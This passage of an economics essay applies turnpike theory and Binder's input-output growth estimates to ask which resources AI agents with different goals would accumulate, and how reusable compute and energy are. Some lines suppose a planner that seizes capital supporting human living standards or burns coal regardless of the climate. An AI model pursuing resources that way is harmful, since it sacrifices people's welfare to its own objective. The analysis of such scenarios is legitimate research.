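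This corresponds to the economy's slower solution, in which everything grows by 1.25 and only orchids have a price above zero. Zalai doubts that such extra solutions have any economic relevance. He argues that economists should reject any solution in which the goods people consume are worth nothing, because such an economy could not last. That is a good reason to set the slower solution aside for an economy that has to support its workers. But for a single agent that wants only orchids, the slower solution gives the right value for its spare equipment, which is zero.

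Few goals are as narrow as this one. Suppose an agent's score is its number of paperclips multiplied by its number of orchid beds. It would grow orchids at full speed from the first period, because each period's delay would cut its score by a fifth. But it would also need paperclips, so it would keep the rest of its equipment close to the turnpike until near the end. Heating the orchids would reduce its paperclip count by about 18%. The agent would hold a slightly smaller version of the common bundle, plus a greenhouse that no other agent has. So a stock that needs an early start pulls an agent away from the rest of the bundle only when the goal gives the agent no use for anything more.

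### When general stock can make it

Now suppose that a cloning laboratory can make a bed of orchids in one period out of 5 units of energy equipment, with no orchids to start from. The agent has two pure routes. It can breed from its one bed, which gives $1.25^T$ beds after $T$ periods. Or it can grow its equipment for $T-1$ periods and convert it all in the last, which gives

$$\frac{2^{T-1}}{5}$$

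beds. The second route starts far behind but gains on the first by a factor of 1.6 every period. The table also has a column for an agent that shifts its mix towards energy equipment before converting, as the paperclip agent did.

| Periods | Breeding from one bed | Converting at the end | Converting, with the mix adjusted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.80 | 2.22 |
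| 4 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 4.76 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.20 | 9.57 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 102 | 307 |

Of the two pure routes, conversion does better when there are at least five periods. If the agent adjusts its mix first, conversion does better with at least three. With ten periods, the agent should even let its original bed die. Keeping the bed heated and growing would give it 9.3 beds at the end, but the equipment this takes from the first period onwards would otherwise have grown into about 57 more beds. So an agent that wants only orchids would first let its existing orchids die, and for most of the ten periods it would be hard to tell from the paperclip agent.

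The crossing point depends on three numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the growth factor of the general stock, $g$ the growth factor of the specialised stock and $K$ the amount of energy equipment that one unit of it costs. Conversion wins once

$$T>\frac{\ln(\alpha K)}{\ln(\alpha/g)} .$$

In the example, this gives a crossing point of 4.9 periods. If a bed cost 500 units of energy equipment, a hundred times as much, the crossing point would come only ten periods later, at 14.7. The difference between the growth factors has a much larger effect. If orchids still cost 5 units but bred by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.25, the crossing point would come at 45 periods.

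Without the laboratory, $K$ is infinite and breeding is always better. So specialised capital makes agents diverge in two situations: when general stock cannot produce it by any route, and when the agent doesn't have enough time for the general route to catch up. A longer deadline would make the agent rejoin the others in the second situation but not in the first.

### Data, animals, models and places

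How often are real stocks like the orchids without the laboratory? It depends on details that the word "specialised" hides.

An agent can postpone collecting much of the data that only its own goal requires. If it wants a billion simulated chess games or a detailed map of the sea floor, it can build up computers and ships first and then collect the data faster than it could have at the start. It can't postpone recording events that happen only once. An agent that wants to explain how the fish in a river changed over fifty years has to take samples in the first year, because no amount of equipment in year 49 can recover them. Sometimes there is a substitute, such as layers of sediment, and the agent can weigh the low cost of sampling early against the higher cost of using the substitute later. But sampling a river costs little, so this agent's holdings could differ from the others' by only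 one small field station.

Living populations come closest to the example, as long as nobody can build the organism without a parent, but the breeding rate still matters. If a bed of orchids needed only a tenth of a bed to produce, the beds could multiply tenfold each period. An agent with ten periods could keep one bed alive and start breeding about four periods before the end, because four periods turn one bed into $10^4$ beds, nearly as many as its energy equipment could heat. A goal that involves bacteria therefore hardly affects the early years, while one that involves elephants or old forest affects them from the start because they breed slowly.

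An agent makes a specialist AI model, trained for one task, out of computing equipment, energy and data, which mostly belong to the general stock. The model itself looks like goal-specific capital, since its weights may be useless for anything else. But the agent usually does better to train it late, when it has more computers and better methods, and a model from the first year would probably be out of date by the last.

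Training can also involve steps that adding computers doesn't shorten. If the model has to learn from six year-long field trials in sequence, the agent must leave the turnpike at least six years before the end. This minimum doesn't grow with the horizon, so an agent with fifty years could follow the common path for more than forty of them. An agent with only five years couldn't finish the training.

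An agent can't produce a second copy of a unique site, such as the only deposit of some mineral or the best mountain for a telescope, but it may be able to buy the site with general-purpose resources. It can do this later only if the owner is still willing to sell, no rival has bought the site, and the price has risen more slowly than the agent's wealth. If the agent doubts that any of these conditions will hold, it should buy the site, or an option on it, at the start.

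An observer could infer something about the goal from the purchase. Its effect on the rest of the agent's holdings would depend on the price. Because growth is proportional, an agent that spends a quarter of its starting stock on a site has a quarter less general stock in every later period than it otherwise would, in the same proportions. A site that takes nearly all of the starting stock leaves hardly any general stock to compare.

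### Several equally fast paths

In the cases so far, agents diverge because of stocks that lie outside the turnpike. They can also diverge on the turnpike if more than one set of proportions gives the highest growth factor.

In the two-good example, every plan on McKenzie's facet except the turnpike itself soon had to leave equipment idle. With other technologies, several balanced paths can last. Suppose a second kind of computing equipment had the same recipe as the first and worked equally well in every recipe for equipment. An agent could then hold the two kinds in any ratio and still double its stocks every period. In *Gale Economy with Investments and Limit Technology*, Panek (2022) calls such a family of equally fast paths a "multilane turnpike" and proves that the best plans over long horizons stay close to it in almost all periods.

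That leaves open which kind of computing equipment an agent holds. Suppose that proofs run only on the second kind. If switching used up no resources, the proof agent could use the first kind for years and switch just before the end at no loss. But if switching used up any resources, the agent would do better to hold the second kind from the beginning, because doing so wouldn't slow its growth. The paperclip agent would have no such reason to hold the second kind. The two agents would then differ from the first period, even though both could grow at the fastest possible rate.

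An exact tie is unlikely, because any small difference in the recipes would break it. Near ties are more likely, and over a realistic horizon they can have much the same effect. When straying from the turnpike lowered the growth factor by at least a tenth, the paperclip agent could stray for at most eight periods under Radner's theorem. If the loss were only a hundredth, the limit would rise to 91 periods, so the theorem would not rule out straying for the whole of a fifty-period horizon. If other paths are almost as fast, an observer may therefore learn very little from knowing that a turnpike exists.

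*Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy* (Panek, 2020) considers an economy in which the technology, and with it the set of fastest lanes, can change from one period to the next. Panek assumes that one lane, the "peak" turnpike, stays among the fastest until the end of the horizon, with each period's output serving directly as the next period's input. If the supporting prices never rise and do not fall too sharply, a best plan that reaches this lane stays close to the set of fastest lanes until the last period, though not necessarily to the peak lane itself. The theorem doesn't show that every best plan reaches the peak lane, and Panek leaves open the case in which no such lane exists.

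### When agents direct the research

In Keeler's twisted turnpike model, technology changes in the same way for every planner, and no planner chooses what to invent. In this setting, the relative prices associated with efficient plans converge under weaker assumptions than the stocks do, so agents with different targets would come to agree on how much one resource is worth in terms of another.

An agent that invests in research chooses how its technology develops. Panek (2022) criticizes most of the literature for either keeping technology fixed or treating its improvement as "a peculiar gift of God or of nature", and builds a model in which improvement requires investment. In each period the planner invests part of the output and returns the rest to production. The investment determines which processes will be available in the next period. Without investment the technology stays the same,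 and more investment makes it at least as good as less would. The planner never loses a process it already had.

A weak form of the turnpike result still holds, but only on the further assumption that every technology any investment programme could reach fits inside one limit technology, which itself cannot make something out of nothing. The best plans then stay near the paths of fastest growth in almost all periods, wherever the economy starts.

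The two-good example shows why different goals need not lead to different research. Suppose an agent can choose one of two projects before the first period. The first reduces the computing equipment needed to make a unit of computing equipment from 0.3 to 0.2 units, and the second reduces the computing equipment needed to make a unit of energy equipment from 0.4 to 0.3 units. The growth factor rises from 2 to 2.29 with the first project and to 2.15 with the second. The first helps more because the turnpike contains twice as much computing equipment as energy equipment, so the saving applies to more units.

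The proof agent never does worse with the first project. The paperclip agent needs mostly energy equipment at the end, so with two to four periods it makes more paperclips by picking the second project. With five or more, it also does better with the first. So a long horizon can make agents agree about research for the same reason it makes them agree about stocks.

Research on a final product works differently. Suppose the paperclip agent could halve the equipment that goes into a paperclip. This would double its final count, as one extra period of growth would, whether it made the discovery in the first period or just before the last. General research that raised the growth factor from 2 to 2.2 would multiply the final count by 1.1 for every remaining period, so it beats the better paperclip if at least eight periods remain. In that case, if the two projects need the same resources, the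 agent should do the general one first and leave paperclip research until later. This assumes that each project is quick. If the paperclip project took nine periods out of ten, however many people worked on it, the agent would have to begin it almost at once, as it would with a slow-breeding orchid.

Agents could still diverge if discoveries build on one another. Suppose two research directions offer almost the same growth, and each discovery makes the next one in the same direction easier. A small difference in goals might lead two agents to start in different directions, and each would then have a reason to continue. Under Panek's assumption that all possible technologies lie within one limit, the agents' stocks would have to end up near the same family of lanes if the horizon were long enough. But the family may have several lanes, and the horizon may be short. If one agent took the first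 project above and the other took the second, and neither could copy the other's discovery, they would have different turnpikes. One would hold 1.69 units of computing equipment per unit of energy equipment and the other 1.82, until each began to convert.

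## What would the bundle contain in a fully automated economy?

The ratio of one unit of energy equipment to two of computing equipment came from invented recipes. For the online series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did the same kind of calculation with real recipes. He assumed that robots and AI systems do all the work people do today, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Such an economy would double about once a year. The calculation also gives the turnpike, which is the proportions in which the economy's industries would grow.

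### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Every five years the US Census Bureau surveys what businesses buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. Binder used the tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors and record everything in dollars. He needed three matrices. Matrix $A$ gives the dollars of each good that a sector uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. $K$ gives the dollars of buildings and equipment of each type that must be in place per dollar of yearly output. $D$ gives the yearly cost of replacing what wears out. If $x$ is the list of yearly outputs, and nothing goes to households or exports, then

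$$x=A\,x+D\,x+K\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The last term is the new capital that lets output rise. If every sector grows at the same rate $\lambda$, this becomes

$$(I-A-D)\,x=\lambda K\,x .$$

As in the two-good economy, a leading eigenvector gives the largest workable growth rate and the mix of sectors that achieves it. Time is now continuous, so $\lambda$ is a yearly rate, not a growth factor. A rate of 0.56 multiplies the economy by $e^{0.56}\approx1.75$ in a year.

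Suppose an economy has only one good and, with invented figures, that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, takes 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment in place. The remaining 40 cents pays for new equipment, so the economy grows at $0.4/0.7\approx0.57$ a year. If the same equipment ran 40% more hours a week, a dollar of output would need only 50 cents' worth of it and 7 cents of replacement, and the growth rate would rise to about 0.86.

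Binder added two sectors, robots and data centres, to replace human workers. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case and works nearly all the time, so it does the work of about four employees who cost $70,000 a year each. A server costs $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and it replaces about 130 workers. That last figure is very uncertain, since it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. Binder therefore also ran a case in which robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. These are the growth rates per year:

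| Plant use | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

In emergency use, plants run around the clock, as they might in a war, with realistic pauses for maintenance. The central rates of 0.56 and 0.79 correspond to doubling times of 1.2 years and about 10.5 months. Robots and computing slow growth very little, because they cost little compared with the factories and machines that every economy of this kind needs.

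Binder cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem to argue that the fastest-growing mix is unique and includes every sector. An industry that sells only to households violates the theorem's condition, as the orchids did, and its share of the mix is zero. Many service industries are still included, because companies buy lunches, office space and legal advice.

### Mostly buildings and machines

The fastest-growing mix differs greatly from today's US economy. These are the sectors that Binder lists, at central costs:

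| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share rises sixteenfold, while robots and data centres together account for less than 2% of output. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally because they are in current dollars, and relative prices would change a great deal as the economy rebalanced.

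Even so, few people writing about AI risk would expect this list. The AI risk literature usually suggests that an AI agent would gather compute, energy, money and influence. Of these, only compute is in the table, in the last row.

Part of the explanation is that the table shows what the economy produces in a year, while an agent's bundle consists of what it holds. Metal goes into buildings and machines almost as soon as it is smelted, so an economy that spends 6.7% of its output on primary metals would hold hardly any raw metal. By contrast, the stock of data centres is worth about three times the sector's yearly output, because on Binder's figures a server earns about $140,000 a year, a third of what it costs. That stock is still worth only 1.5% of the whole economy's yearly output.

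An input's share is only its cost as a fraction of the economy's output, so an input with a small share can still be essential. Every sector uses power, for example, and with fixed recipes no amount of extra machinery makes up for missing electricity.

Computing's share is also small because in the model it only replaces the workers of 2017 and never improves production methods, such as how steel is made. An agent that expected computers to improve its methods would want more of them, and the last column of the growth-rate table shows roughly how much this would slow its growth. In emergency use, an agent with ten times as much computing as production required would grow at about 0.46 a year, as the economy in that column does, instead of 0.79. It might grow somewhat faster, since it wouldn't also need the more expensive robots. After one year it would have at least 72% of the output of an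 agent that kept to the bundle, and after five years perhaps only a fifth. So for a year or two, an agent could hold far more computing than Binder's mix contains without losing much.

Money and influence are missing from the bundle because no industry in the tables produces them. The planner in turnpike theory directs a whole economy and has nobody to pay or persuade. But an agent that owns one company among many could own only data centres and buy its steel from other companies. Binder's proportions apply to a whole economy, or to an agent large enough to supply itself.

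### Other countries and other power sources

To check that the result wasn't peculiar to the United States, Binder calculated growth rates for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors and free labour. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39 a year. Ireland and the United Kingdom had the highest, at 1.14 and 0.92, but he excluded both because multinational companies book profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere and because the UK capital data had a problem. The other sixteen averaged 0.54, the same as the US figure on these tables.

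This is good evidence that the speed doesn't depend on one country's statistics, but weaker evidence about the bundle, because Binder compares only growth rates. Germany and France could reach their growth rates with quite different mixes of industries, and France's rate of 0.68 is well above Germany's.

Changing the power supply makes a larger difference. In emergency use, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 if the economy replaces fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and to 0.50 if it replaces them with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, but total demand for electricity still rises by 42%, and the new plants need more capital per unit of power. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is probably too high for an economy that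 relies on this design alone.

These figures show how agents' goals could affect the bundle from the beginning. Coal could power an economy many times the size of today's, but burning that much would do catastrophic damage to the climate. An agent that cared only about its final stock of paperclips would have a reason to burn it. An agent that cared about the climate along the way would build solar panels or reactors instead, grow more slowly and hold a different mix of equipment in every year. The turnpike theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about agents whose goals concern only the end point.

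### Starting from today's economy

Reaching the fastest-growing mix takes time because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a summary for general readers, describes a 71-sector model of the transition. A planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more, and must keep people's consumption at its present level.

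Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because current production is far below what fast growth requires. Utilities (mostly electricity) are the slowest of the important sectors. With plants running as they do now, their output doubles after 4.3 years, again by 6.2 years and again by 7.7. In emergency use, the doublings come after 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. By the third doubling, the economy is growing almost as fast as the 71-sector tables allow. If new capital takes half a year to become useful and the economy reinvests at most half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even in emergency use, and the second takes another 2.3.

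Binder found that the planner would save at most a few months by demolishing existing capital, such as shops and offices, and reusing its components, even if it could recover an unrealistically high fraction of them. The United States has roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets, mostly in sectors that a fast-growing economy would need much less of. But most of this capital produces things people need, so the planner can't free it without lowering living standards, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

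The first of these reasons depends on what the planner wants. A planner with no interest in human living standards could take over the capital, labour and electricity that support them. The second reason would hold for any planner. Houses are capital that serves human purposes, and an agent that inherited a country full of them would still have to build most of its factories from new materials.

### Does the planner's goal matter?

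According to Binder, any long-term optimal plan should reach the maximum growth rate and stay there for most of the period. When setting up the transition model, he adds that the planner could maximize electricity or shoes, and the choice would hardly matter. This applies the claim that a goal-neutral bundle exists to a real economy.

The model doesn't test it. To run the calculation, Binder had to give the planner some objective, and he chose the largest $z$ for which

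$$x(T)\;\ge\;z\,v,$$

where $x(T)$ is the list of sector outputs at the end and $v$ is the turnpike mix. In other words, the planner's final target is the turnpike itself. This is like telling the paperclip agent to finish with one unit of energy equipment for every two of computing equipment. It would have no reason to leave the turnpike at the end, and there would be no conversion phase to observe.

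That is a reasonable choice for Binder's purpose, which was to find out how quickly the US economy could reach maximum growth. For a planner who wants shoes, the support comes from turnpike theorems such as Tsukui's, but these don't specify how many years before the deadline the shoe planner's stocks would start to differ from the electricity planner's. In Radner's version, that depends on how much growth an economy loses by straying from the turnpike, and Binder doesn't calculate that loss. A direct test would be to run the 71-sector model once each for shoes, electricity and computer chips, and compare the stocks year by year.

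The answer could matter a good deal for plans of about ten years. All three planners start from the same economy, so they would spend the first few years moving to the same mix. Electricity is slow to expand because power plants need so much capital, so the electricity planner would probably start shifting to power plants several years before the end. That might leave only a short period of growth on the turnpike, while a planner with thirty years would have a much longer one.

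Consumption during growth also complicates the claim, because the savings rate is a preference about the whole period, like a preference for clean power. When Binder let people's consumption grow with the economy, a planner who reinvested at most 30% of output took 3.8 years to double utilities in emergency use, compared with 2.4 years at full reinvestment. The slower economy also never reaches the mix in the table, because at least 70% of its output keeps going to whatever its people want to consume.

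### Chips, ores and unfinished buildings

The most persistent objection to the series concerns computer chips. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that how fast the economy could grow from what exists today is a separate question from how fast it could grow once its industries were in the best proportions. In the second case, Binder argued, chips are too small a share of capital to hold back growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and a larger chip industry could make up for the long lead times. The reader was not persuaded and thought chips might become the bottleneck by about the fourth doubling.

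Binder conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. His data make this likely. The government reports capital stocks for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 sectors is assigned its group's average capital per dollar of output. A chip factory is therefore treated as needing no more capital per dollar of output than other electronics makers. If it needs several times as much, the true bundle contains more chip-making equipment than the table shows and grows somewhat more slowly.

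Some limits may also not show up as inputs. The calculation lets any sector grow at the common rate as long as the others supply it, so it can't represent a process that takes years to learn or know-how that only a few firms have. If recipes are fixed and such a limit held chip production to 30% growth a year, everything that needs chips would eventually slow to that rate, however small chips' share of output.

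Depletion is a problem for turnpike theory in general, since von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit. Binder estimated that as the best ores run out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times, which together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. But people have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain. A fivefold increase would need more oil than there is. If all extraction, including fossil fuels, took five times as much capital, growth in emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.50. A reader pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that there were plenty of substitutes.

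Depletion doesn't slow growth much, but it keeps changing the proportions of resources the economy needs. Each time the economy doubles, it has to put a slightly larger share of its resources into mining or change how it makes power. This resembles Keeler's twisted turnpike, in which different planners stay together on a path whose proportions change.

Construction delays have a similar effect. A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and concrete that produce nothing until it is finished, and the loss is far greater in an economy that doubles every year than in one with 5% interest rates. In emergency use, an average building delay of six months lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and two years lowers it to 0.49. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay is about half the building time, because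 materials arrive gradually.

Delays also change what an agent holds. At a growth rate of 0.68 a year, the stock of buildings half a year from now must be $e^{0.34}\approx1.4$ times today's. If materials arrive at a steady pace, an average delay of six months means a building takes about a year from first delivery to opening, and an agent on the turnpike would have unfinished buildings worth a little over 40% of its finished ones. With all of these costs included, but still with full reinvestment, Binder's estimate of the growth rate is 0.59 a year in emergency use.

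### Who would buy it all?

Other critics doubt that this would happen soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Fast growth would require, among other things, quick automation of the whole economy, no scarce physical inputs, and customers for the output.

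The essay is about GDP and doesn't discuss Binder, who counts physical output and doesn't try to convert it to GDP. Binder's readers also raised the essay's point about customers. One asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that automated factories can keep building factories without any customers, and that governments could always use the output in an arms race. The reply is sound for an agent that owns its factories, since on the turnpike the factories themselves take up the output, but the question remains open for companies that have to sell what they make.

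Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and it limits what an observer could predict from the analyses. If the economy grows at 5% a year, it won't double within an agent's ten-year plan, and the common proportions will be of little use to that agent.

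### When the recipes improve

The later parts of the series relax the assumption that production methods stay the same. In the first of them, Binder considers only methods that exist or once existed, but lets the economy choose among them now that labour is cheap and time is expensive. His central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

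An economy without human workers needs no office blocks. Leaving out offices and commercial buildings is the largest saving of capital, so construction would probably make up less than 19.5% of the bundle. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so cheap machines that wear out sooner are a better choice than durable ones.

The bundle would, however, contain more robots and computing. Binder puts the cost of replacing a worker at about 8% of the worker's present wage, so almost every industry would save money by using more labour and less equipment. The size of the shift depends on how easily labour can replace equipment. If, for illustration, each 1% fall in the relative price of labour raised its use relative to equipment by about half a percent, the ratio of labour to equipment would rise to about three and a half times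 its present level.

Older production methods are useful again when labour is free, because they used more labour and less capital. The maximum growth rate the US economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Binder identified 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare across time, and for each used the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The cheapest methods were mostly from the earliest years for heavy industry and from 1987 for machinery. Together with the other improvements, this gave growth rates of 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

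The fourth part is about energy. Binder calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. An economy can't grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. In the version of the model without offices, electricity generation with current technology pays back in a month, and the economy grows at 1.15 a year. The longest payback time, about six weeks for oil and gas extraction, would allow growth of 9 a year. If present-day solar panels supply all the power, electricity's payback time rises to 1.6 years, which caps growth at 0.64 a year, and the economy grows at 0.48. Energy production has the longest payback time in both cases, but the cap it sets is close to the economy's growth rate with solar panels and far above it with fossil fuels.

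That could change again with better technology. Today's panels contain a lot of material because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a minimal system to last one year, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, and estimated that it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Some components, notably a newer kind of solar cell, are not yet produced at scale. After allowing for factories and transport delays, he estimated that an economy limited only by energy could still double every ten days to a month.

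Energy supply would then no longer limit growth. Binder expects that mining and smelting could keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from first principles. If one of these took longest to reproduce, the economy would have to hold more of its capital in it. Chip factories and robot plants might then take the place that construction and machinery have in the table for 2017 methods.

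## How easily can compute and energy be turned to other uses?

In the two-good example, all equipment wore out after one period, so no agent had to find a new use for an old machine. Real chips, power stations and factories last for years. An agent that stops growing and starts making paperclips has to reuse, sell or scrap what it owns. The more it would lose by doing so, the more reason it has to hold assets suited to making paperclips from the beginning. The loss depends on whether every goal requires the asset, how much of its value survives a change of use, and how fast it wears out or becomes obsolete.

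### Energy

Usable energy is the closest thing to a resource that every goal requires. The total amount of energy never changes, but its capacity to do work runs down. Steam can drive a turbine as long as the surroundings are cooler, but once its heat has spread into the air, the same energy can no longer drive anything. Every process that runs at a finite speed uses up some of this capacity, whether it bends a wire or heats a greenhouse.

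Thinking is no exception. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

$$E=kT\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before, so two possibilities become one and the memory's entropy falls by $k\ln 2$. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature the minimum is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

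Today's chips are nowhere near this floor. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules each. Erasing 16 bits at Landauer's bound would take about fifteen million times less. So physics guarantees that the proof agent needs energy but says very little about how much, and better chips could greatly change the proportion of power stations to computers on the turnpike. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the bound. It would have to keep all its intermediate results, or clear them by running the calculation backwards.)

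The electricity an agent can actually get is less universal than this suggests. Coal keeps for years, but electricity has to be used or stored almost as soon as a power station generates it. In a footnote to its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, repeats its 2012 observation that nobody can buy electricity in large commercial quantities and store it for later. Batteries have since made this less true, though Binder's solar design stored only four hours' worth.

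How easily energy can be turned to other uses also depends on where it is. Bitcoin miners earn a digital currency by running computers around the clock. They need little besides cheap power and an internet connection, so they have gone wherever power was cheap. *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026) profiles Ben Gagnon, who has mined in remote oil fields on natural gas that producers would otherwise have burned off. That gas was presumably worth very little to anyone far from the wells.

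On the public grid, the scarce resource is often the connection, meaning the lines, substation and permission that let a site draw a given number of megawatts. A new connection can take years to get, and its owner can't move it to another town. So an agent that accumulates "energy" mostly accumulates power stations and connections, which can serve almost any goal as long as the work can be done where they are.

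### What compute is good for

Compute helps only as far as thinking holds a goal back. Suppose planning takes up a tenth of the paperclip agent's time, and smelting and bending take up the rest. Infinitely fast computers would then speed it up by a factor of 10/9, or 11%. More generally, if thinking takes a fraction $p$ of the time and better computers make it $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

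$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s},$$

which can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. A proof agent with $p=0.99$ could gain up to a hundredfold. An orchid agent without a cloning laboratory has to wait for its plants to breed, and gains nothing.

Better ideas can also remove the physical delay, for example if a computer works out how to build the cloning laboratory. That gives nearly every agent a reason to want some compute, though the amount could differ greatly from one agent to another.

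Chips also vary in how many kinds of computation they can do. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of simple calculations at once, and programmers can choose which ones. That is why chips designed to draw video games can also run weather models and train neural networks. Google's tensor processing units are less flexible but faster at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Some designers have gone further and made chips that run only transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If researchers moved to another type, those chips would lose most of their value.

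Switching away from a custom chip is expensive even while the chip is still useful, because software written for one company's design usually needs rewriting for another's. *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, an analysis by the consultancy BCG, includes custom chips among the things that make switching so costly that buyers can no longer play suppliers off against one another.

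Bitcoin-mining chips are an extreme case of specialized hardware. A mining machine takes a summary of recent transactions, attaches a number, scrambles the result twice with a function called SHA-256, and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the machine tries another number, repeating the process trillions of times a second. The circuits cannot do anything else, so they are useless for AI.

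### When bitcoin miners turned to AI

Over the past three years, bitcoin miners have run something close to an experiment on reusing compute and energy. In late 2023 Gagnon, chief mining officer of the Quebec company Bitfarms, concluded that its most valuable asset was its power supply. Gagnon wanted to demolish the mines, sell the chips and deliver the electricity to industrial customers at new plants on the same sites. At that stage, the plan was open to any customer who needed a lot of power.

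The choice of AI came in March 2024, when the miner Core Scientific agreed to turn a mining facility in Austin, Texas, into an AI data centre and rent the buildings and power to CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. Gagnon became chief executive of Bitfarms that July, and the company renamed itself Keel Infrastructure in April 2026. According to Tully, Keel now expects its income to come from long-term leases.

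Bitcoin miners had moved to single-purpose chips about a decade earlier, although Tully calls the mining chips GPUs. Selling GPUs would have been puzzling, because AI companies were desperate for them. CoreWeave began by mining Ethereum, another digital currency, on ordinary GPUs, which are more flexible, so it could offer the same kind of chip to customers with other work.

In *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*, Amir (2026) reported in June that the data centre developer AiOnX had agreed to pay $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets. AiOnX plans to convert the mines into AI data centres for the largest cloud companies, so it is presumably paying mainly for land and power. We can't tell from the price how much of the miner's value came from each.

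Buildings and cooling fall in between. Core Scientific's deal included its buildings, while Gagnon planned to knock the mines down. A typical mine blows outside air past its machines. Nvidia's recent AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling, so converting a mine means replacing most of its cooling equipment even if the building stays.

### Renting and trading compute

GPU owners don't have to find a new use for their chips if they can rent them out. The rental market is now large, and its prices move a lot. The blogger Friedman, in *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, described a 44% fall in cloud rents, to between $1.80 and $4 an hour, as more than 300 providers entered the market. One-year contracts for an H100 then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

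By early September, renting an Nvidia H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The article attributes the rise to companies falling back on older chips because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer ones. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) puts the rise over the year to late November at nearly 60% and mentions tighter credit as another possible cause, since companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent existing ones.

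In May, however, rents for the H200, the H100's successor, fell from $7 to about $4 an hour in three weeks, according to *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*, from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. An agent that planned to sell chips in a particular month to pay for its paperclip machines would be taking a considerable risk.

The price of renting an H100 at any moment is also hard to determine. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One reason is that rentals differ in several ways. In an example quoted by the trading news site Markets Media, Brett Harrison, who runs the trading company Architect, says the chip may use either of two kinds of server connection, the customer may have reserved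 it or not, the provider may be a giant or a specialist, and the machine may be in America or Asia.

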